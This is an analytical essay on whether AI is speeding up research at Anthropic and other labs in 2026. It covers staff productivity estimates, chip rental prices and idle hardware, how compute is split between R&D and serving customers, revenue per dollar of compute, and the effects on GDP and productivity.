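It isn't clear what staff mean by "4×". Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in April 2026, suggested a strict interpretation in which the AI tools are as valuable to the company as having its technical employees do everything four times as fast without AI, including meetings and thinking. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that point, and according to Mowshowitz he expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15× to 1.3× in 2026. People who answer a poll may be thinking only of the projects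 where AI helps most, or of work they wouldn't have done without it.

METR had criticised this kind of evidence before, in its May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026). The report used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. Anthropic was using the survey as evidence that AI had not taken over research, so the criticism applies to low estimates of AI's contribution as much as to high ones.

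The 26% figure comes from a more systematic exercise, described in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then rated each kind on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously. The obvious weakness is that Claude both investigated and rated the tasks.

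Even if the ratings are right, handing 26% of the work to AI makes researchers only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74), assuming that work took up 26% of their time and now takes none. To reach a tenfold gain, they would also have to do the other 74% about 7.4 times as fast. So if Cotra's estimate is correct, most of the gain must come from tasks that people still lead or share with AI.

### Whether the speed-up will feed on itself

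Better models make researchers faster at building still better ones. Cotra argues that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year, much sooner than most outside researchers had projected. Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation from Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. Todd's extrapolation starts from the automation figures above, which cover only a few months.

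METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's analysis of the bottlenecks is redacted, so outsiders can't tell how strong that finding is.

Acceleration can continue without compounding, though, because ideas get harder to find. On the assumptions behind the labor table above, Anthropic's gain from AI would need to grow almost tenfold every year just for the company to stay at twice its old pace, and even faster for it to keep accelerating. Faster growth in R&D compute would lower this requirement, which is another reason Tadepalli's question about chips matters for the forecast.

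AI's weaker judgment could also limit how much it speeds up AI research. On November 20, METR published a broader set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes a warning that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's time-horizon measurements. Models continued to improve exponentially on some kinds of work but remained weaker where a program can't check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

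AI research includes designing useful evaluations and choosing what to investigate next. If such judgments take a tenth of a researcher's time and AI can't speed them up, help with everything else can't raise productivity more than tenfold, which is already Cotra's estimate for today.

Researchers can partly make up for AI's weak judgment by testing ten ideas instead of working out which one is best, but the extra experiments need chips. The weaker AI's judgment remains, the more the next stage of acceleration is likely to depend on R&D compute.

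### Laboratories other than Anthropic

METR treats its 1.4× figure as a check on the result for Anthropic, not as the pace of the whole industry, and offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4× and 1.9×. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, so the 1.4× figure could underrate them.

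Anthropic has also scored OpenAI's models on its own index, and those scores show no similar acceleration. They rose from 127 for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 149 for o3 in April 2025, or about 24 points a year. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, they rose another 27.4 points, or about 17 a year. The earlier period includes the one-time jump to reasoning models, and three models are too few to tell whether the pace picked up during 2026. OpenAI's pretraining loss did start falling faster that year, but the cause could be AI assistance, bigger training runs or renewed attention to pretraining. METR has examined OpenAI from the inside too, in a three-week exercise with Redwood Research, but it tested how well the company monitors its AI agents, not how fast its research is moving.

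Other leading developers probably get some of the same benefit, since OpenAI's best models are about as capable as Anthropic's. How much they gain may depend on how much compute they add. In Tadepalli's model, a developer whose researchers become ten times as productive can do research ten times as fast if it also expands its R&D compute tenfold, but only 3.5 times as fast if it adds no chips.

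## Where the hardware goes and whether it is used

The price of renting AI chips rose in 2026. It would have fallen if companies were adding chips faster than anyone could use them. Idle chips would be another sign of a surplus, and millions were not running at any given time, but the main reason seems to be that installing them takes months.

### From sale to operation

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of them were running. This range is inferred from sales, not a direct count of running chips. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, those running in December were the ones sold by September, or about 16 million. With a two-quarter delay, the figure is about 12 million.

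The evidence on the lag comes mostly from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. In May 2025 it disclosed a gap of about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale well before a cloud company receives the chips, for example when it sells to a server maker.

Fast growth and installation delays are enough to explain the four to eight million idle H100-equivalents, or 20% to 40% of everything sold, without a glut. If the stock grows by a factor of g a year and installation takes t years, the share in operation is g^−t. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so a three-month delay would leave 76% in operation (3^−0.25) and a six-month delay 58%. If the stock had grown only 1.3×, the same delays would leave 94% and 88%.

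Chips can also sit idle because a building or its power supply isn't ready. This keeps them off the rental market, so the chips that are running become more expensive to rent. Chips that have power but no work lower prices instead, because their owners try to rent them out.

Some of the capacity that Anthropic has ordered depends on buildings and loans that its suppliers don't have yet. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic's updated prospectus for its stock market listing, which reports about $895 billion in spending commitments. About $214 billion of that is for arrangements that can still be terminated or that depend on conditions such as the supplier securing financing, facilities or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of a commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda doesn't secure a lease. Nearly all of the $214 billion falls due after September 2027,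 so it is more relevant to future delays than to chips idle today.

### What a busy chip achieves

Even a busy chip runs well below its peak speed because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or for other chips to finish their share of the work. In a large training run, a single failure can also stop thousands of chips.

A training run's share of peak speed is the computation the model needed divided by the computation the chips could have done in the same time at full speed. Training a Transformer takes about 6 FLOP per token for each parameter in use, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s would finish in about 7 days. If the run takes 17 days, the chips achieve roughly 40% of peak.

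Recovering the other 60% takes better engineering, or chips with faster memory and connections, so researchers couldn't fill it just by having more ideas. These improvements don't show up in H100-equivalents, which measure peak speed.

Memory matters even more when a model answers users, because the chip has to keep reading the model's parameters as it generates text. In September 2026 customers paid 39% more to rent an H200 than an H100, although the two chips have the same peak speed and differ mainly in memory.

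Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6×. Each unit of peak computing speed could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Newer chips and better software could both have contributed.

### Rental prices through autumn 2026

The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May. The later figures come from several different measures.

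| Date (2026) | Chip | Price per hour | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | H100 | $2.69 | Ornn, a trading platform for computing time |
| September 7 | H100 | $3.28 | Ornn |
| September 7 | B200 | $6.75 | Ornn |
| Mid-October | H100 | $2.74 | Index of actual transactions |
| Mid-October | H100 | $3.53 | Median of 36 advertised prices |
| November 28 | B200 | $9.52 | "Implied" market price |
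| November 28 | B300 | $10.85 | "Implied" market price |

The Ornn figures are from 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The October figures are from EconoTimes (2026), *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, and the November figures are from EconoTimes (2026), *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*.

Prices measured in different ways can't be combined into one trend. In October, the advertised price of an H100 was 29% above the transaction price, a gap about as large as the increase up to May. The 41% jump in the B200's price between September and November could therefore be partly or wholly due to a change in how the price was measured. Prices also swing within weeks. In the last week of November, the B300's price fell 5.7%, while prices for the B200, H100 and H200 all rose.

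The H100's price is still hard to reconcile with a glut. The chip came out in 2022. If each dollar buys 30% more computation every year, an H100 should rent for roughly a third of its original price after four years, because customers can do the same work more cheaply on newer chips. Instead its price rose 22% in a month. The newer B200 does the work of 2.5 H100s, so in September it cost $2.70 per H100-equivalent. An H100 cost about 21% more for the same peak speed. 정 attributes the demand for H100s to companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

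The short seller Michael Burry argued in 2025 that big technology companies were inflating their profits by overstating how long AI chips stay useful. Judging by these prices, old chips have so far held their value better than his argument implies, though that could change quickly if the shortage ends.

### Accounts of a shortage

In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes this to AI agents. An agent can work for hours on a single request, and a software engineer running several agents can use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year.

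Providers responded by tightening usage limits or charging by use instead of a flat fee. Anthropic seemed to have the worst shortage of capacity. Its services broke down often, and at least three times its attempts to free up chips accidentally made its coding agent, Claude Code, perform worse.

Anthropic's accounts are stronger evidence than these anecdotes. In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, about $5.0 billion of it on short-term commitments. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), the company said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts and blamed the extra cost for much of its operating loss that quarter. A company with idle chips would have little reason to pay such a premium.

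High prices rule out a general glut, but they don't show that researchers are using chips well. Customer demand could keep prices high even if most experiments led nowhere. Companies that fear falling behind may also pay for unpromising research as long as investors fund it. Judging how well researchers use chips requires knowing how much of the hardware goes to research.

### How laboratories divide their compute

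Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on running models for customers in 2025. The first figure comes from press reports, which described it as the cost of training models. Epoch AI derived the second from a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that 60% of the $4.5 billion in revenue went on serving customers. This counts every cost of serving customers as compute, so it probably overstates their share of compute spending, which works out at about 40%.

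By the first half of 2026, the share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to serving customers had fallen below a third, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in those six months. If all the compute that didn't serve customers went to R&D, Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on R&D compute, or about $12 billion at an annual rate, which is 2.9 times the 2025 figure.

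This slightly supports Tadepalli's argument that growth in R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. The midpoints of the two periods are nine months apart, so growth of 2.9× is roughly 4× a year. That is fast, but it matches the growth in Anthropic's total compute spending and doesn't show that R&D compute started growing faster.

Final training runs probably take only a small part of R&D compute. At OpenAI in 2024 they took about 10%, on the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A rough calculation gives a similar share for Anthropic:

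- With 1.19 million H100-equivalents at 40% of peak speed, Anthropic could perform about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP in a year.
- Ten models at 10^26 FLOP each would use 10^27 FLOP, or about 7% of that.
- If R&D takes two-thirds of all compute, those ten models account for about a tenth of R&D compute.

Ten is an assumption, and some Claude models may have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, but Anthropic's capacity also grew during 2026, which lowers the share. Anthropic therefore probably uses most of its R&D hardware for work other than training the models it sells, such as testing ideas, generating training data or running AI agents that help researchers.

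Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives a different breakdown. During the week of July 13–20, safety work used about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute and AI-driven research and development used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). IT之家 notes Anthropic's caution that the 6% doesn't measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. The 12% is also compatible with Claude leading 26% of the company's research and development, since the 26% counts tasks and some tasks need far more chips than others.

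Neither number separates experiments from final training. Regular figures of this kind could still become useful, because compute is among the easiest research inputs for outsiders to verify. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic making this argument.

The way Anthropic divides its compute shows how much it values its experiments. In the first half of 2026 it earned about $16 billion in revenue while using less than $3 billion of compute to serve customers, so each dollar of that compute brought in more than $5. It was also limiting customers' usage because it didn't have enough chips. Moving chips from experiments to customers would probably have raised revenue quickly, although the next customer might have paid less than the average one. Anthropic kept most of its compute in R&D anyway, which suggests that it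 still had experiments it considered worthwhile, though it could be wrong about their value.

### xAI and Meta

xAI is the clearest case of a company with more hardware than it could use. It built its Colossus data centers in Memphis at record speed, but its Grok models never caught up with the leaders. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone was nearly half of the capacity xAI had at the end of 2025.

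Second Thoughts concludes that xAI, now part of SpaceX, couldn't make use of the site. But xAI may have lacked customers more than research ideas, and it was planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The price was also attractive. At September's rate of $3.28 an hour, $15 billion would rent about 520,000 H100s for a year.

Renting out chips has since become a large business for SpaceX. By October, its agreements with Anthropic were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). At full delivery, they come to about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Even a company with excellent researchers might rent out its chips for that much.

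The deal also shows why looking for idle chips can miss a company whose hardware has grown faster than its research. When one developer can't use its chips and another is short, the second developer runs them instead.

Meta is harder to judge. At the end of 2025 it owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the world's total and more than OpenAI rented. Second Thoughts says that Meta has never produced a leading general-purpose model and blames dysfunction and turnover among its leaders. But outside estimates suggest that only about half of Meta's AI compute went to frontier AI in mid-2025. The rest mainly ran large Transformers that select the posts and ads people see and are very good at holding users' attention. That work was profitable but unrelated to catching up with OpenAI.

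Meta shifted toward frontier AI only in late 2025, when it offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised them plenty of compute. It also began renting chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which suggests that it either had little idle hardware or was renting ahead of need. A new team takes time to produce a model, so Meta's capacity at the end of 2025 is a poor guide to what its researchers can do with it.

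Google shows that owning the most chips isn't enough either. It had about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but about half of its capacity went to its cloud business and some went to products such as recommendation systems. Google DeepMind probably had no more compute than OpenAI. In spring 2026, Google was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding agents, which Second Thoughts attributes partly to the distractions of a sprawling company.

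xAI and Meta's laboratory together had about a quarter of the five leading developers' compute at the end of 2025. Even if weak research were the whole explanation at both companies, hardware would have outrun research for only that quarter, and Anthropic has since taken over part of it. The AI chips outside the five laboratories run open-weight models and recommendation systems, generate images and video, or serve fields such as biology and robotics.

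### Why better algorithms can raise demand for chips

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its efficient V3 and R1 models around the start of 2025, Epoch AI argued in an essay that AI companies would need more chips. Many commentators had predicted that they would need fewer. The essay describes two effects.

The performance effect applies to training. A better method makes small training runs cheaper and also lets large runs produce more capable models, so large runs become a better investment. Scale-dependent methods strengthen this effect, while distillation adds little to it.

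The substitution effect applies to use. When AI gets cheaper, people buy more of it, especially if it can replace something expensive such as human labor. Whether they need more chips depends on how strongly they respond to the price. Suppose that algorithms become A times as efficient, the price of AI work falls by the same factor, and demand has a price elasticity of ε, which means that usage rises by a factor of A^ε. Each unit of work now needs only 1/A as much compute, so the total compute needed changes by

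A^ε / A = A^(ε − 1)

The table applies this to a sixfold gain in efficiency.

| Price elasticity (ε) | Change in AI usage | Change in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4× | 0.4× |
| 1 | 6× | No change |
| 1.5 | 15× | 2.4× |
| 2 | 36× | 6× |

Better algorithms raise the demand for chips when ε is above 1 and lower it when ε is below 1. Both effects occur in other markets. According to the Epoch AI essay, more efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it, while more efficient cars have mostly saved drivers money. The essay argues against relying on the Jevons paradox, the observation that efficiency sometimes increases the use of a resource, because most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces consumption.

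The essay's main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. This shows that efficiency gains don't prevent a boom, but spending might have risen even faster without them. The 2026 data are stronger evidence, because chip rents rose even though the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year. At the old prices, demand must have grown by more than 4.6×, partly because the models also improved, which brings in new uses that the simple formula leaves out.

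Anthropic fits the same pattern. Its 2026 models took less training compute than outsiders had expected, but the company had no spare chips because it used the rest to run experiments and serve customers.

The opposite would hold once people had about as much AI as they wanted. Conventional computing changed in this way. Between 1959 and 2000, computers became vastly cheaper and American spending on them grew from almost nothing to about 1% of GDP. After the dot-com crash, that share fell even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that markets had become saturated, as happened with smartphones, since people who have one phone get little use from a second. If AI stopped gaining new abilities and most people already had a good enough chatbot, a method that halved the compute per answer would mainly leave chips idle.

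Anthropic would be exposed if that happened, because its compute contracts last for years while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The company has kept some flexibility by securing buildings early for its own data centers but ordering chips only once it knows what it needs. Either side can also end the SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice after initial periods expire in early 2027. A fall in demand would therefore probably show up first in the short-term rental market, as developers handed back their most expensive chips.

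## What the hardware yields in capability, revenue and productivity

Heavily used chips can still be a poor investment if the results aren't worth the cost. By late 2026, AI models could do far more than most forecasters had expected, and Anthropic's revenue had risen above its compute costs. But economists found little evidence of AI's effects in the productivity figures.

### Capability arrived early

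In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of AI forecasts against what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
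| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath miss looks less extreme when measured in time. Models passed 32% about a year earlier than Todd expected. They reached 94% in September 2026, close to the 97% Todd had predicted for 2030. Todd had been unsure whether the faster pace since 2024 would last and had often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

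Some other forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. That forecast was higher than Todd's for 2026. The respondents underestimated results on computer-use tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and, by more, on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual).

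Few people foresaw AI's progress in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

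The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic about capabilities. According to Todd, a good rule would have been to assume that whatever they predicted for six months' time would take six to 18 months. Because these leaders also ordered the chips, the hardware has produced roughly the capabilities its buyers expected, a little late.

### Tasks that a program can't grade

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as FrontierMath, and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. METR's staff likewise found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

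Programming falls somewhere in between, since code can pass every automated test and still be too clumsy for a project to accept. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. The highest score Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* was 49.1%.

Reinforcement learning may explain part of the gap. A developer can use extra chips to generate and grade billions of attempts if a program can check the answers, but if only an expert can judge the work, the expert's time becomes the limit long before the number of chips does. Added hardware would then produce more progress in mathematics than in choosing a research direction or designing a useful evaluation.

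The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker than the evidence that it exists. Rejected papers show that performance is low, but not how quickly it is changing. New benchmarks tend to be hard because their designers choose tasks that current models fail. For example, the best score on FrontierMath before OpenAI's o3 was 2%. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights, but that gap has largely closed in mathematics, where others can check a proof.

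### Revenue per dollar of compute

The table compares each developer's revenue with its total compute costs, including research. The 2025 costs come from press reports. Anthropic's 2026 figures come from its stock market filings, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports those for the first half of the year.

| Company and period | Revenue | Compute bill | Revenue per dollar of compute |
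|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $16.3 billion | $0.80 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $0.66 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $1.82 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.71 |

In 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned enough to pay for its chips. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes OpenAI's audited accounts for that year, which the writer Ed Zitron published and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion, nearly half of them paid to Microsoft, and an operating loss of $20.9 billion.

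Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute then nearly tripled. OpenAI hasn't published comparable figures for 2026, but a rough estimate is possible. The two companies' combined revenue was running at $100 billion a year in July. Anthropic's annual rate was about $46 billion in the second quarter and $68 billion in the third, which leaves roughly $32–54 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so it was probably earning between $0.65 and $1.10 per dollar of compute. OpenAI's best models are about as capable as Anthropic's, so research can't be the main reason the two companies' revenue per dollar of compute differs.

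Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Without the donation charges, it would have made a profit of $1.4 billion. Even with them, it would have broken even if the short-term compute had cost about 11% less.

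The net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and their value rose with the company's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

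The slowdown in sales growth is a better reason for concern. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. Price cuts in new model versions and contractual discounts cost the company about $600 million between the two quarters, Nolan reports, and without them growth would have been about 52%. Mowshowitz mostly blames competition, saying customers disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

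### Commitments as bets on growth

Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure over the next two decades, and the total keeps rising. The amount owed to Google's cloud business grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the company's two filings. The total excludes a further $150–175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

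Anthropic's customers have committed to pay far less than Anthropic itself owes. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. At the end of June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, Kahn reports. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has to pay $70 billion within 12 months. The contracted revenue would cover about 15% of that.

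The next table compares that $70 billion with the revenue Anthropic would have at different growth rates, starting from the third quarter's $17 billion.

| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue over the next four quarters | Revenue per dollar of committed spending |
|---|---|---|
| None | $68 billion | $0.97 |
| 10% | $87 billion | $1.24 |
| 24% | $120 billion | $1.71 |
| 47% | $195 billion | $2.78 |

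If sales held steady, the commitments would take all of Anthropic's revenue. Its sales need to grow about 24% a quarter for it to earn as much per dollar of compute as it did in the third quarter. That is about half its latest growth rate, but the company expects growth to slow over time. The calculation assumes that it rents no compute beyond what it has already committed to.

Anthropic has to order computing capacity before it knows what demand will be, because large data centers take a year or more to build. If a developer orders enough for demand to triple each year for two years, it will have 9 times its present capacity. If demand only doubles each year, it will need 4 times its present capacity, and more than half of its chips will have no paying use. A developer that orders too little has to turn customers away or rent at short notice, which was part of the reason for the $5.0 billion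 of short-term compute.

Forecasters have so far underestimated revenue more often than they have overestimated it. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which very powerful AI arrives especially fast, projected that the largest developer would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the frontier developers by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

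### The effect on GDP

Building data centers has added surprisingly little to the American economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) puts spending on data centers and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. He used the Federal Reserve's large macroeconomic model to compare the present economy with one that had no boom, and estimates that the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026.

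The effect on GDP is small because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Furman puts data center spending at 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend and assumes that the United States imported 75% of the extra. Imported equipment counts as investment, but imports are subtracted when calculating GDP, so about 1 percentage point cancels out and about 0.3 is left.

According to Furman, the boom in AI stocks matters more to the economy than the construction. Shareholders who feel richer spend more, and the stock boom and construction together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The economy was already near full employment, so some of the extra demand raised interest rates and held back other investment. Construction of offices, factories and other commercial buildings, excluding data centers and power, fell 13% in a year, though the AI boom may not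 be the only cause.

The later estimate is a better guide to what the boom has added than an earlier calculation by Furman, which seems to contradict it. Furman found that, excluding data centers and information processing technology, American GDP grew at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Unlike the later estimate, that calculation doesn't account for the imports that came with the investment, or for what people would have spent and built if interest rates had been lower.

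Furman's *What If?* estimates that growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second if the buildout ended and the AI stock gains disappeared. That is far short of a recession, but Furman warns that the model handles the financial system poorly and can understate effects.

### Risks from borrowing

The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global economy, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought share prices still looked stretched on some measures, despite recent falls.

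Financing is circular when a supplier supports its own customers. Broadcom and Google both supply Anthropic and have agreed to cover part of any losses lenders suffer on its data centers. If Anthropic's growth stalled, they could lose sales and have to pay out on these guarantees at the same time. Trouble at one developer could spread in this way, which Furman's model would not capture.

The amounts at risk may grow considerably. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) that the buildout could cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or about 3.6% of American GDP a year. That is a larger share of the economy than the country spent on past booms in railroads, highways or telecommunications. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) adds that developers increasingly rely on forms of debt that hide the real risk.

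### Why productivity has barely moved

None of Furman's 0.6% comes from AI making people more productive. He thinks such gains are beginning but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Other economists disagree about whether the gains exist.

*One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the optimistic view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and the economy is entering a "harvest phase". Imas at first saw no effect in national statistics, but changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*).

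The pessimistic view rests on a stricter measure than labor productivity, which is output per hour worked. Labor productivity grew about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but it can rise because firms use their existing workers and machines more intensively. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimates how much output grows after allowing for labor, equipment and how hard firms use them. That growth was just 0.07%, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. One year of such data is noisy, but Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. They think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

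One explanation is that investment has run ahead of returns. Data center spending of $840 billion a year is more than eight times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July. This comparison overstates the gap, because the equipment lasts several years and serves many other customers, but it shows how much growth investors are counting on, and that growth may not come. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) recounts that the economist Daron Acemoglu looked at the kinds of tasks AI was meant to do in 2024 and found it difficult to arrive at very large gains for the whole economy. Models have improved greatly since then, which weakens his argument.

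The other explanation is that organizations adapt slowly. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) write in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that technologies with many uses usually get better and cheaper first, then firms adopt them and invest, and national productivity rises only later. Firms first have to redesign jobs and retrain staff, which costs money before it earns any. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years.

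Surveys fit this account. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at American firms and found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives reported productivity gains, but the measured gains were smaller.

If slow adaptation is the main reason, firms that already use AI should be using it more and more intensively. Anthropic's customers seem to be doing so, as the company reports net revenue retention of approximately 900%, meaning that existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. Slow adaptation therefore looks like the better explanation for now, although Anthropic's customers are probably keener on AI than the average firm, and spending more on a tool doesn't prove that it makes a firm more productive.

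Even so, waiting may not help today's investors. Railroads and fiber-optic cables can still be useful if customers take decades to arrive, but chips normally lose most of their value within a few years as computation gets cheaper, although the present shortage has held their prices up. If most firms need five years to reorganize around AI, the gains will go mainly to whoever owns the chips in use by then.

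### Profit and research progress

A developer can lose money while its research speeds up. The filing that disclosed Anthropic's operating loss also contained a warning that the company might "imminently" reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The loss came from expensive chips and donation charges. Much bigger losses later could come from customers adapting too slowly or from the company ordering too many chips, and neither would mean that researchers had run out of good ideas.

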